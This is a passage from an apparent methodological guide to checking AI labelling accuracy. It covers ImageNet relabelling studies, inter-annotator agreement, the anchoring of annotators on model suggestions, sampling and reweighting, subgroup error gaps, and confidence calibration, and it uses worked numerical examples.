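In an earlier study from March 2026, covering 625 of the classes, Kisel and colleagues found that EVA-02's accuracy hardly changed under the new labels, going from 90.1% to 90.0%. About 5.8% of the pictures counted as right only under the old labels, which nearly balanced the 5.7% that counted as right only under the new ones. For GPT-4o, those shares were 3.6% and 9.6%. The largest gain in accuracy was 10.8 points, for PaliGemma 2. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the study counted every answer as right on the 4.3% of pictures that showed none of the classes.

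Scores on the new labels aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones, because a model is now right if it names any of the valid classes. Such scoring rules can have a large effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ReImageNet to correct part of ImageNet-Hard, a test made of pictures that CLIP had got wrong. Accepting both old and new labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels, on the pictures that had any, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. The second rule gives no credit for naming objects that aren't in the picture, and such answers made up 13% of the model's original successes.

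The ReImageNet labels aren't final either. Guo compared them with a relabelling from 2020, in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% according to ReImageNet (after leaving out pictures with an unsure annotation) and 15.7% according to the 2020 labels. The two relabellings agree for only 86% of the pictures on whether the original label is right.

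### When the model disputes a reference label

Kisel and colleagues' annotators took a second look at 2,972 pictures whose original labels they had rejected. The review of GPT-4o's disagreements mentioned earlier was part of this work. For each picture, the annotators saw their own first answer, the original label, SigLIP 2's label and GPT-4o's label, in random order and without their sources. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that conflicted with the annotators' first one on about half of these pictures. The table shows what the annotators then decided, in per cent, depending on whether they had first given the picture one label or several.

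| Decision | One label | Several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or added GPT-4o's label | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| Kept at least part of their first answer, without GPT-4o's | 30.9 | 47.5 |
| Chose something else | 16.5 | 3.0 |

When the annotators sided with GPT-4o, trained people had missed or misnamed something, so a single pass by one person is not a safe reference for difficult pictures. But accepting the model's label in every dispute would have introduced a wrong label about half the time. The pictures were unusually hard, so these results don't show how often people or the model make errors on ordinary ones.

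Disputed labels are still worth checking for mistakes. Guo found that when all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong 61% of the time.

But checking only the disputes, where the model and the reference label disagree, overstates a model's accuracy. Suppose the biologist has 1,000 photographs with reference labels, of which 50 are wrong. The model is right on 30 of those 50 and makes the same mistake as the annotators on the other 20. It is also wrong on 80 photographs with correct reference labels. Its true accuracy is 90%, but its measured accuracy is 89%, because the 30 correct answers count as errors and the 20 shared mistakes count as successes. If she reviews the 110 disputes and corrects the 30 wrong reference labels, measured accuracy rises to 92%, which is further from the true 90% than before. She also needs to review a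 random sample of the agreements to estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

### Annotators who see the model's answer

Showing annotators the model's label and asking them to correct it might save work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main part of the experiment, workers tagged 200 quotes from conversations about health and COVID vaccines in New York with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

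Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators saw GPT-4's tags, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so anyone judging quality by agreement would have thought the labels had improved.

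Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in a number from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while assisted annotators applied it to 19.

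The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with those from GPT-4, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference.

Some of GPT-4's tags may have been good ones that people had overlooked, and the experiment can't show which set of labels was better. Either way, labels that depend on GPT-4's answers can't be used to measure how often GPT-4 is right. The effect may be smaller for tasks with clearer answers than identifying themes in a conversation.

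Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had more encouraging results. Eighteen people marked events in surveillance videos and labelled them normal or abnormal. With suggestions from a CLIP-based system, the average time per video fell by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Annotators became more consistent with each other, but the variety of labels they used changed little. The study was small, and Gutiérrez and colleagues don't rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

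The type of work may explain why only one of the studies found a time saving. A suggestion does part of the tedious work of marking where an event starts and ends, but an annotator has to read a quote even when a label is suggested. A reasonable compromise is to let a model propose boxes or time segments but hide the class it predicts.

The ReImageNet annotators saw OpenCLIP's guesses, so part of SigLIP 2's gain on the new labels could be due to annotators accepting the kind of answer that CLIP-type models give. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind without such help, but annotators choosing from a list of ten animals don't need it.

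### Mistakes that all the annotators share

The seven ReImageNet annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. Volkov and colleagues concede that this may have affected how the annotators understood some classes, such as the abaya, a loose robe that many women wear in the Middle East. The annotators studied unfamiliar classes online, but if all seven still mistook an abaya for a cloak, their labels would agree and a model that recognised the abaya would be marked wrong. Adding another annotator from one of the same countries would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

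Lack of expertise has the same effect. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from the viper. The annotators settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. Only 70% of the original labels were right, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 64% when measured against them and 84% when measured against the expert's labels.

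### How much agreement is enough

Two annotators can agree often without being reliable. If 90% of the photographs show an empty field and both annotators answer "empty" 90% of the time at random, they will agree on 82% of the photographs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

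where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Girrbach and colleagues used kappa to check the classifier that had labelled perceived race in LAION-400M. Two people labelled 648 images, choosing from seven race categories and "unclear". Kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between each person and the classifier.

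If everyone used the eight answers equally often, chance agreement would be 1/8, or 12.5%. A kappa of 0.654 would then correspond to an observed agreement of 0.125 + 0.654 × 0.875 ≈ 0.70, and a kappa of 0.638 to about 0.68. The two people would therefore have disagreed on about 30% of the images, and the classifier would have disagreed with them only slightly more often. With 648 images, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

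The classifier matched a person's perception about as well as another person did. The classifier and the people also tended to confuse the same groups, such as East Asian and Southeast Asian, or White, Latino and Middle Eastern. But the researchers had balanced the images by the classifier's predictions, which they say raised the agreement between the two people compared with other studies. The figures may not hold for the full dataset, in which the classifier labelled more than half of the people "unclear".

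Kappa can also be low when percentage agreement looks high. The two ImageNet relabellings agreed on whether the original label was wrong for 86% of pictures. They marked 11.1% and 15.7% of the labels as wrong, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.111 × 0.157 + 0.889 × 0.843 ≈ 0.767. Kappa is therefore only (0.86 − 0.767)/(1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.40.

For a rare class, Vanbelle and colleagues also describe positive agreement, which is twice the number of items that both annotators put in the class, divided by the sum of the numbers that each put in it. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the pictures according to one relabelling, 15.7% according to the other, and about 6.4% according to both, so their positive agreement is 2 × 6.4/(11.1 + 15.7), or 48%. If two annotators agreed this poorly about badgers, the biologist couldn't use their labels to tell whether a model was good at finding badgers.

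### What "ground truth" means for a perceived attribute

More annotators would help settle whether a photograph shows a badger, but not what race a person is. Girrbach and colleagues stress that their labels record how a person looks to others, which may differ from how that person identifies. They warn that automatic labelling on this scale can turn the perceptions of a particular time and society into "a seemingly objective ground truth".

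The right reference depends on the question. If the newspaper wants to know whether its pictures give readers the impression that most executives are White men, it needs to measure readers' perceptions, using annotators who resemble those readers. If four out of five annotators see a person as Latino and one sees the person as White, the reference should record that split, because a majority vote would discard the minority answer. But if the newspaper wants to know how many Latino executives it has photographed, it needs the executives' own descriptions of themselves. Adding more annotators can't replace those descriptions, and high agreement would show only that the annotators shared the same assumptions.

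### A protocol for reference labels

A pilot will show where the biologist's written class definitions fail. Two or more people separately label perhaps 100 photographs, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the definitions. Volkov and colleagues had expected their guidelines to be good enough from the start, but new edge cases kept forcing them to revise the rules and send annotators back over pictures they had already labelled. The pilot photographs should therefore stay out of the final test, or the annotators should label them again under the final definitions.

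At least two people then label every photograph in the test without seeing the model's label or each other's. At least one should know the subject, and for pictures of people or homes, at least one should know the place. It also helps to include some items with known answers. Guo had one person check benchmark labels blind, and that person missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among the control items. A second annotator might have caught some of them.

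Annotators need to be able to choose more than one label, "none of these" and "unclear". Without "unclear", they have to guess, and their guesses look like firm answers in the data. The results should include the number of unclear items. In a sample of 200 pictures from another benchmark, ImageNet-A, Guo's annotator marked 60 as unclear and found wrong labels on 10% of the other 140. The error rate for the whole sample is therefore between 7%, if all 60 unclear pictures were labeled correctly, and 37%, if none were.

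When two annotators disagree about a fact, a third person who also hasn't seen the model's label adjudicates, either deciding the answer or marking the item as unclear. For perceived attributes and other judgements, it is better to keep all the answers. After comparing the model's labels with the finished reference labels, the biologist can review the items where they differ and a random sample of those where they agree, with the labels in random order and their sources hidden. She should keep the reference labels from before this review and report the model's accuracy against both the original and revised versions.

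Researchers should report annotator agreement next to the model's accuracy, giving raw agreement and kappa for the whole set and positive agreement for each class. These figures have to come from the labels before adjudication, because adjudication resolves the disagreements. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (2026), the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, already requires researchers to report annotators' qualifications, their training and how much their labels vary. The update also replaces the term "ground truth" with "reference standard".

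## Drawing the sample and measuring errors by group

Most users can afford reference labels for only a small part of an archive. Suppose the development agency has 100,000 photographs of homes, half from region A and half from region B, and wants to know how many show a stove. It draws 500 photographs at random from each region, has people label them, and compares their labels with the model's:

| | Region A | Region B |
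|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a stove | 200 | 200 |
| Stoves the model finds | 180 | 120 |
| Photographs without a stove | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms | 15 | 15 |

The model is right about 870 of the 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 87%. But it labels 39% of the photographs from region A (195 of 500) and 27% of those from region B (135 of 500) as showing a stove, when the true share is 40% in both. Its specificity is 95% in both regions, while its sensitivity is 90% in A and only 60% in B. The agency can use these rates to correct the 39% and 27%, but first it needs to know how precise the rates are, because a different 500 photographs from each region would have given slightly different ones.

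For a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ items, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For sensitivity, $n$ is 200, the number of photographs with a stove. The interval is 85–93% for region A and 53–67% for region B. The gap of 30 points has a margin of about eight points either way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

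The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 stove photographs from region B showed only 40 kitchens, five times each, the model would probably miss the same stove repeatedly, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. In that case, the agency should draw households at random and use one photograph from each.

### Sampling with known probabilities

Each photograph in this example had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each labelled photograph stands for 100 in the archive. The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the agency knows them and none is zero.

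If region B supplied only 5,000 of the 100,000 photographs, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 from B, with perhaps 20 stoves. Drawing 500 from each region would still be better for comparing them, but the agency would have to reweight the results before they described the whole archive. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula for accuracy as

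$$\hat\theta=\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat\theta_j$$

where $N_j$ of the archive's $N$ items belong to group $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy among the labelled items from that group. The model's accuracy is 93% in region A and 81% in region B, so its accuracy on this lopsided archive would be 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 81% = 92.4%. The unweighted figure would still be 87%.

Rare classes also need extra sampling, and the model's own labels can help to find them. Suppose the agency wants to count photographs that show solar lamps, and the model labels 2,000 of the 100,000 photographs as showing them. People label 500 of those and 500 of the other 98,000, and find lamps in 400 of the first batch and 5 of the second. Without weights, the model appears to have found 400 of the 405 photographs with lamps, or 99%. But each photograph in the first batch represents 4 in the archive, and each one in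 the second represents 196. The weighted estimate is therefore 1,600 photographs with lamps found and 980 missed, a sensitivity of 62%.

The estimate of 980 missed lamps comes from only five photographs. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 500 runs from about 420 to 2,270 missed lamps, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 41% and 79%. If the agency can collect more labels, most of them should be for photographs in which the model reported no lamp.

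The user can group items by the model's confidence before sampling, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes this kind of estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people decide the final labels. Precision also depends on how the user divides the labels among the groups. Choi and colleagues simulated using 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The typical error was 4.6 points when every confidence group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when each got a number proportional to its size. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so with equal numbers, too many labels went to groups that were nearly empty. Equal numbers are generally better for comparing groups, and proportional numbers for estimating overall accuracy.

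Some methods set each item's chance of selection according to how likely the model is to be wrong about it. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested this approach on short descriptions of grants to US universities. With well-calibrated predictions, it gave better estimates than sampling by grant size. But when some items had almost no chance of selection, the confidence intervals failed to contain the true value too often. An item with a 1 in 10,000 chance is rarely sampled, and when it is, it counts as 10,000 items in the estimate. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every item made the intervals more reliable.

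### Why partial checks mislead

Many users check a model by looking through the items it has put in a class. In the stove example, the model misses four times as many stoves in region B as in region A, but this check would not show that. It would show that 92% of the reported stoves in A and 89% of those in B are real, so the model would seem to work about equally well in both regions.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a real case of this. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its false-alarm rate was below 1% in every group of comparable postings, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found, so the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones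 that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs.

Checking a few of the other items helps only if the user reweights them. In medicine, patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive test, which causes an error called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the blood-vessel X-ray that served as the reference. Suppose the agency labels all 135 photographs from region B in which the model reports a stove, but only a tenth of the other 365. It would find about 8 of the 80 missed stoves and calculate a sensitivity of 120/128, or 94%, instead of 60%, and a specificity of about 65% instead of 95%. Counting each labeled photograph from the group of 365 ten times removes both errors.

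Checking only disputed items is no better. The biologist who did this overstated her model's accuracy by two points, and the error can be much larger for sensitivity. In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), 220 patients take a new test and an older one. The tests disagree on nine patients, and a definitive test confirms the new test's result for eight of them. If researchers correct only these nine results, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 98% (45 of 46 cases). Its true sensitivity is 86% (44 of 51), because both tests miss six of the same patients. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement.

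Checking only the texts on which several models disagree has the same weakness. In Koomullil's sample of 651 grant descriptions, all three language models differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the texts. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been 0.2%.

Disputed items are also harder than average. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with a human annotator much less often on texts that two other annotators had labeled differently. A sample of only such texts would underestimate accuracy for the whole archive, and a sample of only confident labels would usually overestimate it.

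Convenience samples, such as the first 500 files in a folder or the sharpest pictures, can make error rates look higher or lower than they are. Medical researchers speak of spectrum bias when a study includes very healthy and very ill patients but leaves out the difficult cases in between, which makes a test look more accurate than it is.

Even a perfect random sample from the archive describes only the photographs in the archive. If households in region B sent in photographs only when they owned a modern kitchen, the model might do much worse on the region's other homes. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups may be invalid when data are selected in this way, unless the researcher can justify assumptions about how the selection happened.

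### How much a sample can show

Suppose the model makes no errors on 30 photographs from a mountain district. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The 30 photographs are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 photographs with no errors.

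Small groups also need a suitable formula for the confidence interval. The simplest, the Wald interval, is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 10 correct labels out of 10, it runs from 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty even though only ten labels were checked. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 72% to 100%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two clinical models and found in simulations that Wald intervals were too narrow for groups of fewer than about 100. Only 57 of the 156 subgroups in the study were large enough for an adequate comparison.

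A common sample size is 385, which gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points for a single percentage. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, checked its model labels on a sample of this size. Such a sample is reasonable for one overall figure, but splitting it evenly among ten groups leaves 38 or 39 items in each and a margin of up to 16 points. The margin for sensitivity is wider still, because sensitivity is calculated from the true cases alone.

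To compare two groups, the user has to decide in advance how small a gap matters. The standard formula, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend to studies that also use model labels, gives the number of true cases needed in each group as

$$n \ge \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 60% at the 5% significance level, the agency needs about 30 photographs of stoves per region. It needs about 200 to detect a difference between 90% and 80%, and about 680 for 90% and 85%. Since 40% of the photographs show a stove, its 500 photographs per region are just enough to detect the ten-point gap. It would need about 1,700 per region to detect the five-point gap.

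*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own medical software, treats gaps of up to five points as tolerable and calls comparisons with too few cases inconclusive. A user who follows this example should call a gap tolerable only if its whole confidence interval lies within five points of zero. A small sample will often miss a large gap, so the lack of a significant difference is not enough to call a gap tolerable.

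### How the choice of test changes the gap

The same model and photographs can also produce different gaps between groups when researchers change the details of the test. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*. They tested an original CLIP model on 364 concepts, mostly objects, in Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 annotated photographs. They divided photographs of people into "man" and "woman" groups using words in the annotations, such as "groom" and "bride".

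One of their measures was average precision. To calculate it for umbrellas, one sorts the photographs by their similarity to "umbrella", notes the precision each time another real umbrella appears in the list, and takes the average. The problem is that precision depends on $\alpha$, the share of photographs that show the object:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\alpha\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\alpha)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

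A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a precision of 92% if 40% of the photographs show the object, but 67% if only 10% do. So if umbrellas appear more often in the photographs of women, the model's precision will be higher for women even if it is no better at recognising umbrellas in their photographs.

Hall and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using five photographs without the object for every photograph that contained it, in both groups. The model had seemed to do better on photographs of women for "umbrella", "dress" and "hair", but these gaps shrank or disappeared. The gaps for "earring" and "helmet" reversed. Averaged over all the concepts, the model now did better on photographs of men, whereas the first test had shown no significant gender gap.

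Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem but require a threshold. The researchers chose one for each concept using a fifth of the photographs. When they stopped using very small figures in a photograph to assign it to a gender group, some gaps grew and the one for "wristlet" was no longer significant, probably because the thresholds had changed. The words "mothers" and "children" sometimes referred to animals, and dropping those words reduced the gap for "bear".

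They measured uncertainty with 250 repetitions of the bootstrap, the resampling method also used in the CheXzero study. In a second test, on Dollar Street with two other models, many of the largest gaps were for objects with few photographs. Ranking the gaps without confidence intervals would have put these unreliable results at the top.

Some of the remaining gaps came from the reference labels. The label "base" usually meant a baseball base in the photographs of men and the bottom of an object in those of women. In Dollar Street, about 30% of the "shower" photographs from Asia showed a bucket or basin, compared with under 5% of those from Europe. Hall and colleagues conclude that researchers can use such measurements to decide what to examine more closely in a model, but not to certify it as fair.

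In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) had already called for better documentation of such choices. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) caution against comparing groups by average precision or F1 score when the condition is more common in one of them. They also caution against the most common measure of calibration error, because its value changes with group size even when the model is equally well calibrated.

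### Many groups and small intersections

If the agency makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap (1 − 0.95²⁰). Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to keep that chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The agency has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because the correction doesn't work if it picks the largest gap and tests only that one.

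The choice of comparison group also affects the measured gap. The toolbox compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, which leaves out young men and older women. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) instead compares each group with everyone outside it. If a model does badly on all young people, the toolbox will show a larger gap for young women, because the paper's comparison group includes young men.

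Combining attributes quickly leaves few examples in each cell. If 4% of the homes in region B are rural and in the lowest income band, the agency's 500 photographs include about 20 of them, with perhaps 8 stoves. If the model detects 6 of those 8, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, with an interval from 41% to 93%. The agency could set a minimum cell size, as the toolbox allows, or draw extra photographs from the cells it cares about most.

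Noise can make gaps between small groups look larger than they are. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured how often a model's set of possible answers contained the right one. The gap between groups was 13.5 points for 12 combinations of race and education, 5.0 for race alone and 2.7 for education alone. The paper attributes the difference to broad groups pooling people who differ. But noise in the small groups may account for much of the 13.5-point gap, since the lowest and highest rates listed for the 12 groups are 87.5% and 92.5%, only five points apart.

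### When a model guesses the group

The agency knows which region each photograph came from, but the newspaper may not know the gender or race of everyone in its portraits. Many researchers use a second model to predict such attributes. *VISTA* (2026), a system that groups the faces in long videos by person, needed a vision-language model for 24% of cases involving children under ten and 9% of those involving people in their thirties. The ages were also predicted, and the paper says that its comparison is not a full fairness audit.

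Wrong guesses about group membership can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the agency has lost its region records, and a model guesses the region correctly for 80% of the photographs, regardless of what they show. The stoves in guessed region A are then 80% from A and 20% from B, so the measured sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. For guessed region B it is 66%, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of the true 30.

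The region model's errors can also create a gap. Suppose that the stove model finds 150 of 200 stoves in each region. The region model tends to assign metal stoves to A and clay ones to B, and the stove model is also better at recognising metal ones. The region model wrongly assigns 30 of the stoves found in B to A, and 20 of those missed in A to B. Guessed region A then has 180 stoves found and 30 missed, a sensitivity of 86%, and guessed region B has 120 found and 70 missed, or 63%. The region model is right for 87.5% of these photographs, more often than in the first example, yet its errors create a gap of 23 percentage points where there was none. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) also found that the accuracy of a model that guesses groups doesn't by itself show how well it measures bias.

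*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) studied guessing people's race from their surname and address. Assigning each person to a group whenever the probability passed a threshold generally exaggerated the gaps between groups, by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold. Splitting each person between groups, so that someone with a 70% probability of being White counted as 0.7 of a White person, tended to understate the gaps. Running both methods is a useful check, but the true gap may not lie between the two results.

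The guessing model may also make more errors for one group than another. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used classifiers to audit computer-generated faces, and its attractiveness classifier was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones. The paper argues such errors are unlikely to explain all the differences it found. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) adjusts for wrong guesses by assuming the error rate is the same for everyone in a guessed group. This assumption fails in the second stove example because the guesses are wrong more often for some kinds of stove.

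When people's groups have been guessed, the safest approach is to obtain the real group for a random part of the sample, from records or from the people themselves. The user can then calculate how often the guessed group is wrong, separately for items the main model labelled correctly and incorrectly. If the two rates differ, a gap in the main model's error rate between the guessed groups may come from the wrong guesses.

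### A table to fill in

The user should list the groups before any reference labels arrive and include a separate row for items whose group is unknown. If items in the same group had different chances of selection, each part of the sample needs its own row, and the user has to reweight the parts before combining them. The Wilson formula doesn't apply directly to a reweighted rate, but a bootstrap within each part gives an interval. The notes to the table should give the model version, prompt, threshold, sampling method, number of items marked "unclear" and number of comparisons. The table's first two rows show the stove example.

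| Group | Items in archive | Items labelled | True cases found | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False alarms among non-cases | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 50,000 | 500 | 180/200 | 90% (85–93%) | 15/300 | 95% (92–97%) |
| Region B | 50,000 | 500 | 120/200 | 60% (53–67%) | 15/300 | 95% (92–97%) |
| First group | | | | | | |
| Second group | | | | | | |
| Group unknown | | | | | | |

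## Deciding which model labels to keep

With 1,000 checked photographs, the development agency can estimate how often its model is wrong, but it still doesn't know which of the other 99,000 labels are wrong. If it only needs totals, it can correct them without fixing each label. If it wants to publish the labels or train another model on them, it has to decide which labels to keep and which photographs to have people check.

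### What a confidence score is worth

The obvious guide is the model's confidence. CLIP-type models give a probability for each class, and a user can ask a language model to state a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. To test these numbers, the user sorts the checked labels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

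$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ labels fall in bin $b$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels have an average confidence of 95% and are right 88% of the time, and the other 400 average 70% and are right 72% of the time. The error is then 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 percentage points.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP-type models with 127 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found no consistent advantage in calibration, although early work had suggested that CLIP was unusually well calibrated. Calibration depended on the training data, and models trained on a small LAION subset of 80 million image-text pairs did much worse than ordinary classifiers. Temperature scaling improved the results. It replaces the model's scale with one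 chosen on labelled images, which changes the confidence but not the labels. After scaling on ImageNet photographs, the CLIP-type models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of picture.

There is little evidence on how well newer models are calibrated. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) mentions only a handful of studies of CLIP's calibration. *Language as a Label* (2025), which tested models on pictures of everyday postures, found SigLIP less well calibrated than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2 when all three used the same temperature. A likely reason is that SigLIP is trained to score each image-text pair separately, not relative to other classes.

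Improving a model's accuracy can make its confidence scores less reliable. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 5.0 points for an original CLIP model on four variants of ImageNet. Three methods that adapt the model to the unlabelled test images raised its accuracy from 57.2% to between 58.5% and 63.2%, but also raised its calibration error to between 10.9 and 28.5 points. The most accurate of the three methods produced the largest calibration error. Anyone who adapts a model therefore has to measure its calibration again.

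Language models tend to be overconfident. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, used GPT-4o's stated confidence on three text tasks. If a user kept only labels with more than 90% confidence, the kept labels would be wrong about 14% of the time for misinformation, 16% for headlines' stance on global warming and 17% for the political leaning of news articles. (These rates follow from the share of labels kept and the total error that they report.)

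A model's confidence also doesn't show whether it is applying the wrong definition. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez had nine language models label comments as toxic or not, using either the dataset's own definition or one from another dataset. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their summary for general readers, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech.

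With the right definition, the models were 82.0% accurate and 88.1% confident on average. With a broad definition of toxicity in games, accuracy fell to 76.4%, but confidence was 88.5%. The narrow definitions made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and most of the broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. One borrowed definition slightly improved accuracy even though it was the wrong one for the task. Confidence was not a useful warning with any of the wrong definitions.

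Rewriting the prompt helped least when the models were most confident. Better instructions or examples corrected 52% of errors made with 60–70% confidence, but only 21% of those made with more than 90%. The study used models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and models available in late 2026 may respond better. An easy check is to ask the model to explain the class in its own words and compare the answer with the written definition. Casanova and colleagues found that models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately, although the correlation was moderate.

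### A threshold that is right on average

Suppose the agency keeps every label with at least 90% confidence and checks 1,000 of these labels, 900 from region A and 100 from region B. It finds that 864 of the labels from A are right (96%), but only 56 of those from B (56%). Calibration still looks perfect when the regions are combined, because 920 of the 1,000 labels are right and their average confidence is 92%.

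A stricter threshold can make this worse. Suppose raising the threshold to 91% leaves 700 labels from A, 98% of them right, and 60 from B, half of them right. Overall accuracy rises to 94%, but accuracy in B drops from 56% to 50%. This can happen if the model is confidently wrong about something common in B, such as clay stoves, because a higher threshold then removes B's correct labels first.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that keeping only confident predictions can widen gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves. This method worked better for models that were already equally accurate in every group. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it applies the same scale to every photograph. The agency has to check the kept labels from each region separately.

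### Choosing the threshold with a guarantee

Candès and colleagues propose probably approximately correct labelling, which uses a random sample to choose the threshold so that the final set of labels probably contains few errors. The user sets the maximum error rate for the whole dataset and the acceptable probability of exceeding it.

Suppose the biologist has 10,000 photographs and sets both numbers at 5%. The model labels all the photographs and gives each label an uncertainty score $U_i$, such as one minus its confidence. If she keeps every label with an uncertainty of at most $u$ and experts label the rest, the share of wrong labels in the whole archive will be

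$$L(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{U_i\le u \text{ and model label } i \text{ is wrong}\}$$

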